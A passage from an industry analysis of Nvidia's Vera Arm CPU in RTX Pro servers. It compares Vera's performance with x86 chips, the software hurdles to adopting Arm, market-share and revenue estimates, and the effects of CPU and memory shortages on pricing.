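Coutand bases the newer claim on a model of a 100-megawatt data center. In that model, Vera supports 1.6 times as many agents per watt as "the fastest x86 CPU" and runs agents twice as fast as "the most energy-efficient x86 CPU". The post does not name either chip.

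Each comparison uses the measure on which the x86 chip is weakest. A chip with a few very fast cores will do badly in agents per watt, and one with many slow cores will do badly in speed. A buyer would also want to know how much faster Vera is than the fast chip and how much more efficient it is than the efficient one. Nvidia gives no figures for those comparisons, only the words "industry-leading" and "leading".

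The SPEC scores allow a rough check on efficiency. Two Veras at their maximum of 450 watts each score about 1.03 points per watt, while two EPYC 9965s at 500 watts each score more than 1.2. Adding memory, at 40 watts for each Vera and 100 for each EPYC, changes the results to about 0.94 and more than 1.0, so AMD's 2024 chip is still slightly ahead. These figures use power limits, not measured power, and SPEC does not start sandboxes or wait for models, so Nvidia could be right about agents. But any lead over the most efficient x86 chip is probably small, and in an eight-GPU server, where the GPUs use most of the power, a small lead would barely change the electricity bill.

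### Which processor suits which work

The tests support different choices for different kinds of work:

| Work on the host CPU | Likely better choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling, Python and other steps that an agent waits for | Vera over chips from 2024, but a high-frequency Venice may be faster | Phoronix, Tom's Hardware, DeepInfra |
| Running many isolated sandboxes | Vera per core, with a smaller lead per processor | DeepInfra, Modal |
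| Analytical queries on large tables | Vera over chips from 2024 | ClickHouse, DuckLabs |
| Long queues of small, independent jobs | EPYC 9965 or a 256-core Venice | SPEC scores |
| Serving a model that uses few tools | No clear winner | CPU has little to do once it has enough cores |
| CUDA-X programs | No clear winner | GPUs do most of the work |

Vera is faster than Intel's Xeon 6 at agents' work, by a large enough margin that most objections to the individual tests wouldn't overturn the result. Its lead over AMD is smaller and depends more on which AMD processor it is compared with. A buyer who needs fast cores can get within about 10% of Vera's performance with an EPYC 9575F, at least on SPEC.

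Most of Vera's measured wins are over chips that AMD and Intel launched in 2024, but customers will receive Vera RTX Pro servers in 2027. By then AMD's Venice will be the natural comparison, though buyers of this kind of server may still be choosing between Vera and the older chips until manufacturers adapt their AMD versions to Venice.

### The missing test

None of these results shows how many more tasks a company would complete by choosing Vera for an RTX Pro server. A direct test would keep the GPUs, the model and the agents' tasks the same and change only the host. GIGABYTE's three eight-GPU servers would suit this test. Each should have the same amount of memory and run at the power limits its cooling allows. The AMD server should run once with a high-frequency chip and once with a many-core chip.

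The tasks could come from recordings of a company's own agents, as in DeepInfra's test, but this time the GPUs would have to process them too. Otherwise the test wouldn't measure the time GPUs spend idle or the extra work caused by evicting a waiting conversation's cache. Live models give slightly different answers each time, which can send an agent down a longer or shorter path. Forcing the model to follow the recorded answers would give every server the same amount of work.

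The testers would start with one agent and add more until responses became too slow. At each level, they would record tasks completed per hour, how long typical and slow tasks took, and how much electricity the whole server used. Nvidia should have no objection to tasks completed per hour as the main measure, since its post on fleets of agents argues that buyers should care about completed user sessions rather than the number of cores.

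With few agents, Vera would probably finish each task sooner, but with enough agents to keep the GPUs busy, Vera servers and Intel or AMD servers might complete the same number of tasks per hour. Vera's advantage would therefore depend on how many agents a company normally runs.

Whether a gain is worthwhile would then depend on the server's price. Suppose an x86 server costs $200,000, lasts five years and uses 7 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Owning it costs about $4.57 an hour and powering it costs $0.70, for a total of $5.27. If a Vera server used the same power and completed 5% more tasks per hour, the company could pay about $11,500 more for it and have the same cost per task. With a 1% gain, it could pay about $2,300 more.

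## Will enterprises leave x86?

C.R. Howdyshell, who runs Advizex, an Ohio integrator that sells Nvidia systems, expects most companies to be slow to buy the new servers. Enterprises "set up standards, they live by the standards", he told Martin, and many of them are comfortable with x86 and new to Arm. He called the change "a heavier lift initially" and suspects that the first buyers will be companies that want to be seen as early adopters.

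Howdyshell also thinks that performance, value for money and availability could win customers over, and that Vera could itself become one of the proven standards that companies adopt. He is only one integrator. His company earns money from Nvidia's products, so his doubts are more persuasive than his optimism.

Other accounts support both halves of his view. Techstrong.it's *VMware Moves ESX Toward Arm Servers Amid Growing Enterprise Interest* describes companies as heavily invested in x86 and notes that leaving it would require them to retest applications and replace hardware. But Bernard Golden, a cloud computing specialist, told the same site that Arm had proved cheap to run at the largest cloud companies, and that big customers want the same savings in their own data centers. How soon they can get those savings depends mostly on software.

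### What a move to Arm requires

A program can run on Vera only if every layer of software beneath it also supports Arm.

#### Operating system

Linux is ready for Nvidia's Arm processors. Red Hat, which sells one of the main versions for companies, has supported Grace since release 9.2 of its Arm edition, although the first installations needed several workarounds. It prepared earlier for Vera, promising in January to support the Vera Rubin platform from the day it shipped, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat pledges day-zero support for Nvidia's newest GPUs* (2026). That promise was about Nvidia's racks, so buyers of an RTX Pro server should still check that Red Hat has certified their model.

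Windows Server is not ready for Arm processors. When Pearl-Angeles (2026) invited customers to a Microsoft feedback session on the product in May, one asked about an Arm version. Artem Pronichkin of Microsoft replied that the company was evaluating its options but had no plans, and asked what customers would use it for. One answered that his organization was interested in running it both in the cloud and in its own data center, for containers, web servers and Active Directory, which manages employees' accounts.

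Much business software has no Arm version, so it has to stay on x86. Most Microsoft server applications, including Exchange and SharePoint, require Windows Server (Gaynor, *Windows Server*, 2026).

#### Hypervisor

Many companies run nearly everything in virtual machines. Standard Chartered Bank, a VMware customer, has virtualized 99% of its systems across more than 200 clusters (groups of servers managed together), according to Virtualization Review's *VCF AI Assistants, Gated Lab Licenses and a New Vegas Venue* (2026). For a company like that, the hypervisor matters as much as the operating system.

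Broadcom, which owns VMware, released a preview of its ESX hypervisor for Arm in May, as Ling (2026) announced in *ESXi-Arm 9.1 Tech Preview Download Availability*. The notes that VMware supplies with it list servers with Ampere processors and one with Grace, but none with Vera. They also set out these limits:

- Only Linux virtual machines run on it.
- An Arm server cannot run x86 virtual machines, and administrators cannot move a virtual machine between x86 and Arm servers, or between two kinds of Arm processor. Attempts fail without an error message.
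- The preview lacks vSAN, which pools the drives of several servers, and NSX, which creates virtual networks.
- vCenter, the program that manages the Arm servers, has to run on an x86 server.

A VMware customer therefore could not leave x86 completely even if all its applications ran on Arm. At its conference in late August, Broadcom still called its support for Grace a preview, and Techstrong.it reports no date for a production version.

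Vera can run virtual machines, since DeepInfra used microVMs on it to isolate its agents. Linux also has a hypervisor, KVM, that works on Arm. But a company with hundreds of VMware clusters would have to retrain its staff and replace many of its backup and network tools to switch.

#### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia sells companies a software suite called AI Enterprise, which installs and runs AI models on its GPUs. Nvidia's support list for version 8.1 covers x86 and Arm separately:

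| Component | Purpose | x86 | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver | Lets programs use the GPU | Yes | Yes |
| Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to the GPU | Yes | Yes |
| GPU, Network and NIM Operators | Install and update drivers, network software and packaged AI models across a cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Run:ai | Shares GPUs among teams and jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual GPU Manager and guest driver | Divide a GPU among several virtual machines | Yes | No |
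| DPU Operator | Manages BlueField cards across a cluster | Yes | No |

Containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, have almost everything they require on Arm, but virtual machines do not. An engineering firm that divides each RTX Pro GPU among several designers' virtual workstations could not do so on a Vera server with this version.

The missing DPU Operator matters because Nvidia specifies a BlueField DPU for the whole Vera RTX Pro line. But the list does not yet include Vera, ConnectX-9 or BlueField-4, so Nvidia will have to update it before the servers ship. Nvidia can fix the gaps in its own software but has to wait for Microsoft and Broadcom to fix theirs.

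#### Management and security

Carter told Burke that administrators will be able to manage the ProLiant DL394 through iLO, the controller they already use to monitor HPE's x86 servers.

Security and monitoring programs need more checking. Many hook into the operating system's kernel, so the supplier has to develop and test a separate Arm version. If a company requires a particular malware scanner on every server and the scanner exists only for x86, it cannot deploy Vera, even if everything else works. IT departments would benefit from checking these programs first, because there are only a few and any one without an Arm version can stop the project.

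#### Applications and in-house code

A company that buys its applications depends on the supplier to release an Arm version and to support it. A hospital, for example, would not want to run its patient records system on a server that the system's supplier won't support.

Companies can move their own software off x86 without waiting for a supplier, as long as they still have the source code. Programs whose source code has been lost have to stay on x86 or rely on binary translation.

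Software in containers still needs an Arm version, since containers hold compiled programs. But many open-source projects publish their containers for both instruction sets, and Kubernetes, the usual software for running containers on a cluster, can send each one to a server with the right instruction set.

### Two companies

Suppose an insurer is building a new agent to process claims. The system runs on Linux in 30 containers. Of these, 24 come from open-source projects that already offer Arm versions, and five hold the insurer's own Python code. The last holds a commercial program that reads scanned forms and is available only for x86.

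The insurer's developers rebuild their five containers for Arm and test the system on a rented Arm server. They leave the form reader on an old x86 machine, and the agent sends it scans over the network. If this takes 15 working days at $800 a day, the move costs $12,000. In the earlier price example, a server that completed 5% more tasks was worth about $11,500 extra over its life. If Vera servers gave that gain and cost the same as x86 ones, the extra value from one server would not quite cover the move, but the extra value from ten would be almost ten times its cost. If the GPUs were already busy and Vera completed no more tasks, the insurer would never recover the money.

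A manufacturer with older software would find it much harder to leave x86. Its production planning program runs on Windows Server in VMware virtual machines. Neither Windows Server nor the program has an Arm version, and VMware's Arm preview does not support Vera. Even if Broadcom and Microsoft released Arm versions, the manufacturer would need x86 for the planning program, because the firm that wrote it has closed.

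The manufacturer could still buy a Vera server for new agents. Like office PCs, the agents can query the planning database over the network, whatever processor the database runs on. But running two kinds of server adds cost. If the company has three busy x86 RTX Pro servers and one spare, it can add a fourth busy x86 server and rely on the same spare, for five servers in all. If the new server is a Vera, its Arm containers cannot restart on the x86 spare, so the company needs a second Vera, for a total of six. It could avoid that purchase by also keeping x86 versions of the containers, but it would then have to test every update on both kinds of processor.

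Coding agents are mostly new systems built from open-source tools, so they move easily to Arm, and compiling code is one of the jobs Vera did best. But if the company's finished programs will run on x86 servers, the agent also has to build and test them for x86, because tests on Arm can miss faults that appear only in the x86 version. This is less of a problem for Python programs, and it doesn't affect a company that already runs its software on Arm in the cloud.

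### Who has adopted Arm so far

Measured by revenue, x86 has already lost almost half the server market. The research firm IDC puts the share of other processors, nearly all of them Arm, at 47.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Seminara and Fernandez (2026) in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Surpasses $122 Billion*. Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion*, give 44.8% for the second. The last two columns follow from their figures:

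| Quarter of 2026 | Total server revenue | Non-x86 share | Non-x86 revenue | x86 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $122.6 billion | 47.9% | $58.7 billion | $63.9 billion |
| Second | $166.3 billion | 44.8% | $74.5 billion | $91.8 billion |

Revenue from x86 servers grew by 44% in one quarter, compared with 27% for other servers. Higher prices account for part of the growth, but customers were clearly not abandoning x86.

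Arm's share of server revenue is also weak evidence of what ordinary companies buy. Tom's Hardware's *Arm servers capture over 45% of data center market revenue* attributes that share to GPU clusters and other expensive AI systems. If a rack costs $3 million and an ordinary server $20,000, one rack adds as much revenue as 150 servers. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) found that Arm-based racks had overtaken x86 among servers with GPUs or similar chips. Most of those racks contain Nvidia's own CPUs, which customers don't choose separately from the rest of the system.

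Cloud companies are the other source of growth in Arm servers. TrendForce's *2026 Outlook* attributes the growth to Amazon and Google, which design their own Arm processors, and to Nvidia's racks. IDC's totals combine cloud companies with all other buyers, so they do not show how many Arm servers insurers or manufacturers have in their own buildings. VMware's slow progress on Arm suggests the number is small, since Broadcom would have a strong reason to finish the Arm version if many large customers were waiting for it.

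Cloud adoption could still help Vera indirectly. A company that rents Arm servers from Amazon already has Arm versions of its software, which it can also use in its own data center. Software suppliers also have more reason to offer Arm versions when the cloud provides a large market for them. Liang (2026) argues in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test* that Nvidia needs cloud providers to adopt Vera on a large scale before it can challenge Intel and AMD.

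Nvidia and its partners have so far named mostly AI companies, cloud providers and laboratories as customers. Germany's climate computing center, DKRZ, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026). DKRZ is a research body that runs specialized scientific programs. The New York Stock Exchange is closer to the kind of customer that buys RTX Pro servers, but HPE said only that the exchange was exploring Vera.

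### Supply and price

Howdyshell's point about availability matters more in 2026 than it would in a normal year. *Intel confirms price hikes on select consumer and server CPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the prices of some Xeons rose by more than $1,000 in July. The same month, two people familiar with the talks said that Intel and AMD were signing longer purchase commitments with Chinese customers, according to *Intel, AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese clients* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers* (James, 2026) puts the price rise at over 40% and adds that the deals guarantee quantities for about a year but do not fix prices. Customers were evidently more worried about getting processors than about their price.

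Inventec, which makes server motherboards, expected shortages of CPUs and memory to worsen from the third quarter. Lee (2026) adds in *Memory and CPU supply gaps threaten server shipments in 3Q26* that some companies would not discuss their shortages for fear that suppliers would send the parts elsewhere.

Nvidia presented Vera as a way around this. Marriott told Burke in June that the chip was in full production and that its memory supply was not in doubt. He was more careful about the future and named CPU demand as the biggest risk. Asked, in effect, whether a customer could buy 1,000 Veras on any given day, he said, "We hope that to be the case." He was speaking about HPE's server, six months before Nvidia announced the RTX Pro version.

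Memory prices probably affect the price of a server more than CPU prices do. Suppose a $200,000 x86 server contains two $10,000 CPUs and $40,000 of memory. A 40% rise in CPU prices adds $8,000, or 4%, while a doubling of memory prices adds $40,000, or 20%. Buying a Vera server could avoid the CPU increase but not the memory increase, because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's memory of both types. Still, in the earlier example, completing about 3.5% more tasks would justify spending an extra $8,000, so higher x86 CPU prices could help Vera about as much as its speed does.

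Prices were still rising when Nvidia announced the servers. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported in late November that manufacturers were raising prices months after customers had signed contracts, and that the memory shortage had tripled the cost of high-memory CPU servers. In June, HPE had promised that Vera would be competitive with x86. That could still hold if both kinds of server became more expensive, but the price a buyer is quoted may not be final.

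VMware customers on x86 can save memory in a way that is not yet available on Vera. At its August conference, Broadcom promoted a feature that keeps rarely used data on flash drives and presents those drives to programs as ordinary memory. A server that appears to have 3 TB of memory might then need only 1.5 TB of real memory. Broadcom claims savings of up to 42% on hardware, and Virtualization Review reports that the method slows programs only slightly as long as they actively use less than half of their memory. Linux can also move idle data to flash drives, on both Arm and x86, but a company would have to set this up and test it itself.

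#### Memory modules and later upgrades

Vera uses replaceable SOCAMM memory modules, an improvement on Grace, whose memory is soldered in place. But a company cannot fill a Vera server with spare DDR5 modules from its x86 machines, and it has fewer sellers to choose from because few other servers use SOCAMM.

The number of memory slots also limits upgrades. Giga Computing's Vera server has 16, and probably needs a module in each to reach its full memory speed. A customer who starts with 1.5 TB would fill them with 96 GB modules, and could reach 3 TB only by replacing all 16 with 192 GB ones. The Intel version has 32 slots, so the same customer could fill half of them at first and add 16 more modules later, though the memory would then run somewhat slower. GIGABYTE's AMD server is closer to Vera, because its 24 slots allow only one module per memory channel. Doubling the memory in the Vera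 or AMD server later means replacing modules the customer has already paid for, which is expensive during a shortage unless the customer can sell the old ones.

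## How much business can move?

Nvidia expects $20 billion of CPU revenue this year and thinks it can "more than double" that next year. Martin compares this with Intel's data-center business, projecting revenue of $27.1 billion in 2026, mostly from CPUs. The two totals count different things, so they are weak evidence that Nvidia is about to catch Intel. Most of Nvidia's CPU revenue also comes from customers who would never buy an RTX Pro server.

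### What the sales figures count

Nvidia first gave conflicting accounts of what the $20 billion covered. On the May call, chief financial officer Colette Kress forecast nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" (Nvidia, *Q1 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst asked whether this meant only Vera CPUs sold on their own, and chief executive Jensen Huang said yes. The next day Kress told Yahoo Finance that the total also included the CPUs in Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, as Ranasinghe (2026) reports in *Nvidia Expects $20Bn Revenue From CPU Server Sales*. Nvidia later confirmed Kress's version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyst says Nvidia poised to capture two-thirds of the x86 server CPU*.

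The total therefore depends partly on how Nvidia divides up the price of a rack. Suppose a rack with 36 Veras sells for $4 million. If Nvidia assigns $5,000 of that to each Vera, the rack adds $180,000 to its CPU revenue. At $10,000 each, it adds $360,000, though the customer pays the same price. Dean McCarron of Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, told Tom's Hardware that reaching $20 billion depended on demand and "pricing/revenue allocation".

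Kress also changed the wording of the forecast. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Kress spoke of "demand for approximately $20 billion" of server CPUs and warned that supply was limiting sales. Grace had brought in just over $5 billion in the previous 12 months. Even if all of that fell in the first half of Nvidia's fiscal year, about $15 billion would have to come in the second half to reach $20 billion, when Vera Rubin was only starting to ship. McCarron did expect most of the sales late in the year.

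Nvidia's third quarter ended on 25 October 2026, according to its results, so its fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027. The "more than double" forecast applies to fiscal 2028. Martin dates it to November, but Kress had already given it in August. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, so it expects CPUs to grow faster than the rest of the company.

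Intel's $27.1 billion is a projection for calendar 2026, based on the company's forecast for the fourth quarter. It covers Intel's whole data-center segment, which has included some networking and edge-computing products since Intel reorganized in 2025. The segment took in $16.8 billion in 2025, so the projection implies 61% growth. That is plausible, since Futurum Research's *Intel Q2 FY 2026* (2026) reports 59% growth in the second quarter.

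AMD's data-center segment earned $16.6 billion in 2025, much of it from AI GPUs. According to Mercury, AMD and Intel together shipped nearly 20 million of their main server processors that year, at average prices of about $1,325 for AMD and $1,125 for Intel. If AMD sold a third of those processors, its server CPU revenue was about $8.7 billion and Intel's was about $15 billion. The sum is somewhat below the $30 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the whole x86 server CPU market, which may include other server chips.

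If both companies' CPU sales grow by 61% in 2026, the growth rate of Intel's segment, Intel will sell about $24 billion and AMD about $14 billion. The AMD figure is less reliable because it uses Intel's growth rate.

| Figure | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $20 billion | Fiscal year to January 2027 | Grace and Vera, sold alone or inside larger systems |
| Nvidia, over $40 billion | Fiscal year to January 2028 | The same, if Nvidia's forecast is right |
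| Intel, $27.1 billion | Calendar 2026, projected | CPUs and other products in the data-center segment |
| Intel, about $24 billion | Calendar 2026, estimated | Main server CPUs |
| AMD, about $14 billion | Calendar 2026, estimated | Main server CPUs |

Tom's Hardware expected in May that Nvidia would outsell both Intel and AMD within the year, but it compared Nvidia's forecast with their 2025 sales. Intel has grown so much since then that it should stay ahead in 2026. If Nvidia doubles its CPU revenue, Intel's data-center segment would have to grow another 48% in 2027 to keep up.

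### Market shares with and without Arm

Quartz, citing CNBC, puts Intel's share of the server CPU market at about 66.8% and AMD's at about 33%. Quartz doesn't say what sales the percentages are based on, but they make sense only as shares of x86 sales, because they total 99.8% and leave almost no room for Grace or the cloud companies' own Arm processors.

Adding Nvidia to the 2026 estimates gives a different picture:

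| Company | Estimated server CPU sales, 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | $24.2 billion | 42% |
| Nvidia | $20 billion | 34% |
| AMD | $14.1 billion | 24% |

Nvidia's share is much smaller by number of chips. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Nvidia charges its largest cloud customers about $5,000 for each Vera. At that price, $20 billion buys 4 million chips. Added to the 20 million x86 chips shipped in 2025, those would make up about 17% of the total, or less if x86 shipments grew in 2026.

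Even these figures understate Arm's share, since they leave out the processors that Amazon and Google design for their own data centers. Those chips have no market price. IDC avoids this problem by counting the value of whole servers. Its 44.8% share for non-x86 machines in the second quarter is the best available measure that includes these chips, though expensive GPU racks inflate it.

### Who buys Nvidia's CPUs

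Nvidia has not published a breakdown of its CPU revenue by type of customer. An analyst asked for one on the May call, and Huang described the company's customers at length but gave no CPU figures.

McCarron estimated in May that Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin systems alone would need close to 4 million CPUs in fiscal 2027. At $5,000 each, those CPUs would account for nearly all of the $20 billion, leaving almost nothing for CPUs sold separately. But the GB300 uses Grace, which may be cheaper. If half of the 4 million were Graces at $2,500, the systems' CPUs would account for $15 billion, leaving up to $5 billion for standalone chips. Either way, most of the money comes from CPUs sold as part of a GPU system.

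In the quarter to July, Nvidia's data-center revenue included $49 billion from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, and $40 billion from everyone else. The second figure covers enterprises, but also national AI projects and smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI. Kress attributed the quarter's growth mainly to these AI clouds.

Kress said that over 12 months the car industry bought $8 billion of Nvidia equipment for its own data centers, and that financial services, manufacturing and health care together bought $7 billion. Nvidia's data-center revenue over roughly the same period was about $277 billion, so these four industries made up a little over 5%. If these ordinary companies bought the same share of Nvidia's CPUs, they would account for about $1 billion of the $20 billion.

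Even that $15 billion includes much larger systems than an RTX Pro server. One of Kress's examples was the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, which is investing in a Vera Rubin installation. Retailers, insurers outside the financial category and other businesses would add to the total, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

Cloud providers and AI laboratories also dominate the list of Vera's early buyers, so Liang has good reason to call cloud adoption the key test for Nvidia. Intel has a lot to lose because its recent growth comes from the same customers. But Nvidia could pass that test without persuading any hospitals to leave x86, and strong sales of RTX Pro servers could make little difference to its cloud business.

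### What Vera RTX Pro could take

The $20 billion excludes sales of the new servers, which are due in the first half of 2027. Nearly all of their revenue will therefore fall in fiscal 2028 or later.

An eight-GPU server has two host CPUs, so the sales at stake are twice the number of servers multiplied by the price of a CPU. Both the number of servers and the price have to be assumed. The table uses Morgan Stanley's $5,000 as the low price and $10,000 as the high one, since a company buying ten servers will not get the discount a large cloud company gets. It assumes that every buyer would otherwise have paid Intel or AMD the same amount for two CPUs. The percentages are shares of the roughly $38 billion that Intel and AMD together may earn from server CPUs in 2026.

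| Servers sold in a year | Host CPUs | Sales at $5,000 per CPU | Sales at $10,000 per CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | $0.1 billion (0.3%) | $0.2 billion (0.5%) |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | $0.5 billion (1.3%) | $1 billion (2.6%) |
| 150,000 | 300,000 | $1.5 billion (3.9%) | $3 billion (7.8%) |

The middle row would mean about 17 servers for each of the 3,000 large companies Nvidia is aiming at, which seems ambitious for a first year. The last row is close to the most the market could support at its current size. If Nvidia earned $100,000 from each server, 150,000 servers would bring in $15 billion, as much as the four industries spent on all its data-center products in a year.

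Intel's data-center segment alone is on course to grow by about $10 billion in 2026. Even if Intel lost the entire $0.5 billion, that would equal less than three weeks of this growth.

The mix of servers could change the result considerably. The 50,000 servers in the middle row hold 400,000 GPUs. If customers bought those GPUs in two-GPU servers with two Veras each, they would need 200,000 servers and 400,000 CPUs. At $5,000 per CPU, that is $2 billion instead of $0.5 billion.

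Some buyers would not have bought an x86 RTX Pro server anyway, so part of Nvidia's gain would not come from sales lost by Intel and AMD. Supply could also limit sales. Huang said in May that Vera Rubin would probably be in short supply for its entire life. A Vera in a rack helps Nvidia sell two Rubin GPUs, so if Veras ran short, Nvidia would have good reason to supply the racks first. But this may not happen, since 100,000 Veras would be only 2.5% of the 4 million that Nvidia may sell this year.

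#### The servers that GPUs replace

Intel and AMD could lose more revenue to the GPUs in these machines than to the host CPUs. Suppose an eight-GPU server takes over analytics and simulation from 20 old two-processor servers that a company was about to replace. Intel and AMD would lose the sale of 40 ordinary CPUs, worth about $48,000 at an average of $1,200 each. The two host CPUs in the new server are worth $10,000 at the lower price.

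Nvidia has been making that argument to customers since 2025, and it works equally well whether the host is a Xeon or an EPYC. In this example, an x86 host would recover $10,000 of the lost $48,000, while a Vera host would recover none of it.

### The effect on prices

A company can use Vera to negotiate a lower price on x86 servers without buying any Vera servers. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example wants 20 x86 servers with two $10,000 CPUs each. Its agents already run on Arm, so it can also ask for a quote on Vera servers. If AMD then cuts its price by 10% to keep the order, and the server maker passes on the cut, the insurer saves $40,000, but Nvidia's sales figures would not reflect Vera's effect on the price.

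Small price cuts can lose Intel and AMD a lot of revenue because they apply to the chips the companies still sell. A 2% cut across their $38 billion of CPU sales would reduce revenue by about $0.8 billion, more than losing the host CPUs in 50,000 servers would. It would also hurt profits more, since the companies would still have to pay to make the chips.

A cut that broad is unlikely. Vera costs about four times as much as the average x86 server chip, so it competes only with the expensive ones. If those bring in a third of the $38 billion, Intel and AMD would have to cut the prices of those chips by about 4% to lose $0.5 billion. They could also limit the discounts to customers who are seriously considering Vera. The manufacturer whose planning program runs only on x86 would struggle to get a discount that way, because it couldn't easily switch.

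The CPU shortage weakens the effect further, because a supplier that can sell everything it makes has little reason to match a rival's offer. Nvidia expects supply to limit its own sales until at least January 2028. Vera may therefore do little to lower x86 prices in its first year, though it could make further increases harder where customers can switch.

### Who chooses the processor

In the x86 versions of the RTX Pro server, Intel and AMD compete to supply the host CPU, and Nvidia earns nothing from that chip. With Vera, Nvidia can offer server makers nearly all the main chips in the machine.

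Nvidia has already made this change in its largest systems. Kress said in August that Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of data-center capacity had risen from about $18 billion with its Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. The CPU accounts for only part of that increase, because Nvidia has added other components and newer GPUs cost more. But a cloud company that orders a Vera Rubin rack gets the Vera CPU with it, so Intel and AMD cannot bid to supply the host processor.

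Enterprises may be even more willing to let Nvidia decide. Huang told analysts that customers can still "mix and match" parts, but that most companies lack the skills or desire to. That claim suits Nvidia's sales pitch, but it is probably true of many firms buying their first GPU servers. They often take the configuration that a server maker or integrator recommends. If Dell or HPE started recommending Vera for agents, some customers would buy an Arm server without comparing processors.

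That would matter more to Intel and AMD than the first year's sales. A company that has bought Vera for its agents already has Arm versions of the software and staff who can run it, so Arm is an easier choice for its next server. The x86 makers would also have to win over Nvidia's partners, who may earn more by selling a complete Nvidia system. Intel has some protection because it has agreed to build custom x86 CPUs for Nvidia, so it could still supply the chip when Nvidia chooses the CPU. AMD has no such agreement, and its GPUs compete with Nvidia's.

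For now, customers can still choose x86 versions from Nvidia, and companies with standards like those Howdyshell describes will specify Intel or AMD in the order. Vera's best chance is with buyers who have no such standards, or whose standards cover ordinary servers but not the new AI machines.

The new CPUs would add very little to Nvidia's revenue. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, gives a forecast of $130 billion for the current quarter, which would bring the fiscal year to about $424 billion. CPU sales of $0.5 billion would be about 0.1% of that. Nvidia could afford to price Vera low in these servers if that helped it sell more GPUs, whereas Intel depends on its CPUs for most of its data-center revenue.
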